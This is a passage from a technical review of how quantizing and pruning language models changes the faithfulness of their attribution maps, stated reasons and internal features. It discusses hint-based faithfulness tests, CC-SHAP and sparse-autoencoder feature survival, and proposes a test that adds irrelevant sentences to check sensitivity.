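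The most dramatic case is Llama-3 on BoolQ. Removing one layer left accuracy at 0.82, but comprehensiveness dropped from 0.384 to 0.088 and sufficiency rose from 0.127 to 0.349. A loss of confidence can't easily explain scores that move in opposite directions. With four layers removed, including that one, the scores returned almost to their original values (0.342 and 0.125). The model with one layer removed also had lower comprehensiveness and higher sufficiency on all three multiple-choice datasets, and the scores again recovered at four layers. The later removals might have offset the first, but a problem with the measurements of the one-layer-removed model seems at least as likely.

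Faithfulness fluctuated independently of accuracy in 24 of 30 combinations on the sentiment datasets, but in none of the 30 on the multiple-choice ones. Tropeano and colleagues think this is because the sentiment labels are only one or two tokens long, so noise in a single token has a large effect. Some of these models also performed close to chance. Llama-2 scored 0.494 on SST-2, which has two classes, and 0.491 at every published level of pruning. Its accuracy was stable only because it was already near chance, while its comprehensiveness ranged from −0.012 to 0.246.

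The researchers also compared the top-ranked words with words people had marked as relevant, which is the text equivalent of localization. Agreement with the human annotations fell only slightly under pruning, while faithfulness varied much more. An explanation can therefore keep highlighting sensible words after the model's reliance on them has changed. The human annotations are a weak standard, however, because four annotators marked 23 texts per dataset and, on most datasets, agreed poorly about which words mattered.

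### Reasons that a model states in words

A chatbot can explain its answer in words, but that explanation is more generated text, whereas an attribution score is calculated from how the output responds to the input. The stated reason for calling a review negative might be the word "dull", even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Quantization can also change the wording of a reason without changing the decision, or change how the model decides while the stated reason stays the same. A change in the stated reason is therefore even weaker evidence about what the model relies on than a change in its attribution map.

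*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* examines six models from the Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, after post-training quantization to 4 or 8 bits. The models gave reasons in words and also produced counterfactual examples, which are small edits to a text that should change the model's answer. On average, quantization reduced the quality of these explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%.

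The researchers also asked 48 native English speakers to each rate 15 explanations from three Qwen2.5 models for trustworthiness and coherence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged over the three models, trust in the stated reasons fell from 3.42 at full precision to 3.05 after quantization, and trust in the counterfactual examples fell from 3.90 to 3.16. These averages, calculated from the published ratings, imply larger drops than the 8.5% maximum the researchers report. They also suggest that quantization reduced trust more for counterfactual examples than for stated reasons, whereas the researchers describe the counterfactual examples as more robust.

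If the ratings were spread evenly, each combination of model, precision and explanation type received only about 30, so the differences between individual quantization methods are uncertain. The ratings also don't measure faithfulness. Participants saw the text and the explanation but couldn't check whether the explanation matched what the model had done, so they could have given a high score to a fluent but false explanation.

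Two other tests address faithfulness more directly. One adds a misleading hint to the input, such as a suggested answer, and counts the model's stated reason as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the reason doesn't mention the hint. The other, CC-SHAP, uses attribution to calculate how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the stated reason, then compares the two sets of scores. A CC-SHAP value of 1 means the two sets match closely.

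The tests can give conflicting results. When the researchers quantized Llama3-70B to 4 bits with the widely used bitsandbytes library, its CC-SHAP score on eSNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.741 to 0.278. On the hint test, its share of faithful reasons fell only from 87.0% to 83.4%. The model may have started to draw on different words when writing its reasons without becoming much more likely to leave out a hint's influence.

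The researchers also asked models to name the important words themselves, which falls between the two kinds of explanation. The result looks like an attribution map, but the model writes it as text, so it can be wrong in the same way as a stated reason. The average faithfulness of these explanations fell after quantization in all six models, by 0.005 to 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Changes inside quantized models

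Attribution can also score a model's internal parts. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to find where quantized models lose factual knowledge. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer, then compared the scores before and after quantization. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores fell most in the last two layers. In Llama3-8B, they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones. The Llama3-8B result doesn't fit the researchers' summary that quantization mainly affects the last layers.

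This doesn't necessarily contradict Chung and colleagues' finding that early layers matter most for image maps, because the two experiments measure different things. Wang and colleagues compared fully quantized models with the originals, so a late neuron could contribute less because earlier layers passed it a distorted signal. They also chose four types of fact on which accuracy had dropped noticeably, so their results help to locate a failure the user can already see, but don't show whether a model that still answers correctly relies on different words.

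*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tests whether features identified inside a full-precision model still exist after quantization. Duan used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of more interpretable features. Duan kept the autoencoder fixed and counted a feature as surviving if its activations before and after quantization had a correlation above 0.9. In Gemma-2-2B, 99% of active features survived at 8 bits, 81% at 7 bits and 51% at 6 bits. The remaining features at 6 bits still had a correlation of at least 0.5, so quantization had degraded them but not destroyed them.

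At 7 bits, the model became about 6% better at predicting text, even though nearly a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. That improvement is hard to interpret because the model predicted text poorly to begin with. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 459 at full precision in the main test and 46 in a second test that gave it more context. The feature results don't depend on perplexity. But Duan only simulated the rounding, used only two small models, and didn't test whether the blurred features changed the models' answers.

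Blurring might affect some tasks more than others. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small, heavily quantized models can still write rare words they can no longer define. It suggests that writing a word may need only one feature, while defining it precisely requires combining many, all slightly blurred. The paper leaves testing this idea to future work.

### What counts as irrelevant text?

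Text has no outline that separates an object from its background. Even a description of the plot can be part of a film review's criticism, as in "the plot repeats itself for two hours." Short words can matter as much as long ones, since removing "not" can reverse an answer. The input also includes the instructions. Tropeano and colleagues scored the tokens of the task prompt as well as the text, so their top-ranked words could include parts of the question or the list of possible answers.

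The misleading hints used to test models' stated reasons are closer to what Reviewer 2 asked about than the shared words in HANS. The question can be answered without the hint, so a model that changes its answer because of the hint has responded to something it should have ignored. The hint isn't completely irrelevant, though, since a suggestion from a knowledgeable person would be reasonable evidence, just as grass in a picture is some evidence of a cow.

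One model did much worse on this test after quantization. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, the share of faithful reasons from Qwen2.5-14B on eSNLI fell from 90.0% at full precision to 41.8% after 4-bit quantization with a method called GPTQ. The test counts a reason as unfaithful only if the hint changed the answer, so the hint must have changed at least 58% of the quantized model's answers. The full-precision model was probably less sensitive to the hint, since equal sensitivity would mean it admitted the hint's influence in nearly half of all cases. The quantized model's ordinary accuracy on eSNLI was 78.5%, higher than the original's 69.5%, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

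This result was an exception, since the same model kept at least 89% of its reasons faithful on eSNLI with every other quantization method, including two at 4 bits. Across all 28 quantized models and three datasets, the average fall on this test was 3.4 points, and this one quantized version accounts for more than half of it. The fault therefore seems specific to that version and not a general effect of 4-bit precision. The faithfulness rate also combines two behaviours, following a hint and failing to mention it. Reporting how often the answer changed would show whether quantization had made a model more sensitive to the hint.

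A cleaner test would add text that is certain to be irrelevant. Suppose a passage gives the years a church and a school were built, and the model must say which is older. Adding "The church roof is made of slate" shouldn't change the answer. Unlike deleting words, adding a sentence leaves the relevant text intact and grammatical. If such additions change the compressed model's answers more often than the full model's, compression has made it more sensitive to irrelevant text.

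The test would need a comparison like the one between same-class and random backgrounds in images, because any added sentence lengthens the passage and could distract a weaker model. Researchers could add one neutral sentence about the weather and another of the same length that mentions the school, the wrong answer, in an irrelevant way. If compression increases errors equally with both, the model has become more fragile in general. If errors rise mainly with the sentence about the school, the model has become more easily misled by irrelevant content. Computing LIME scores for the same passages would then show whether the added sentence rises in the ranking when it starts to affect the answer.
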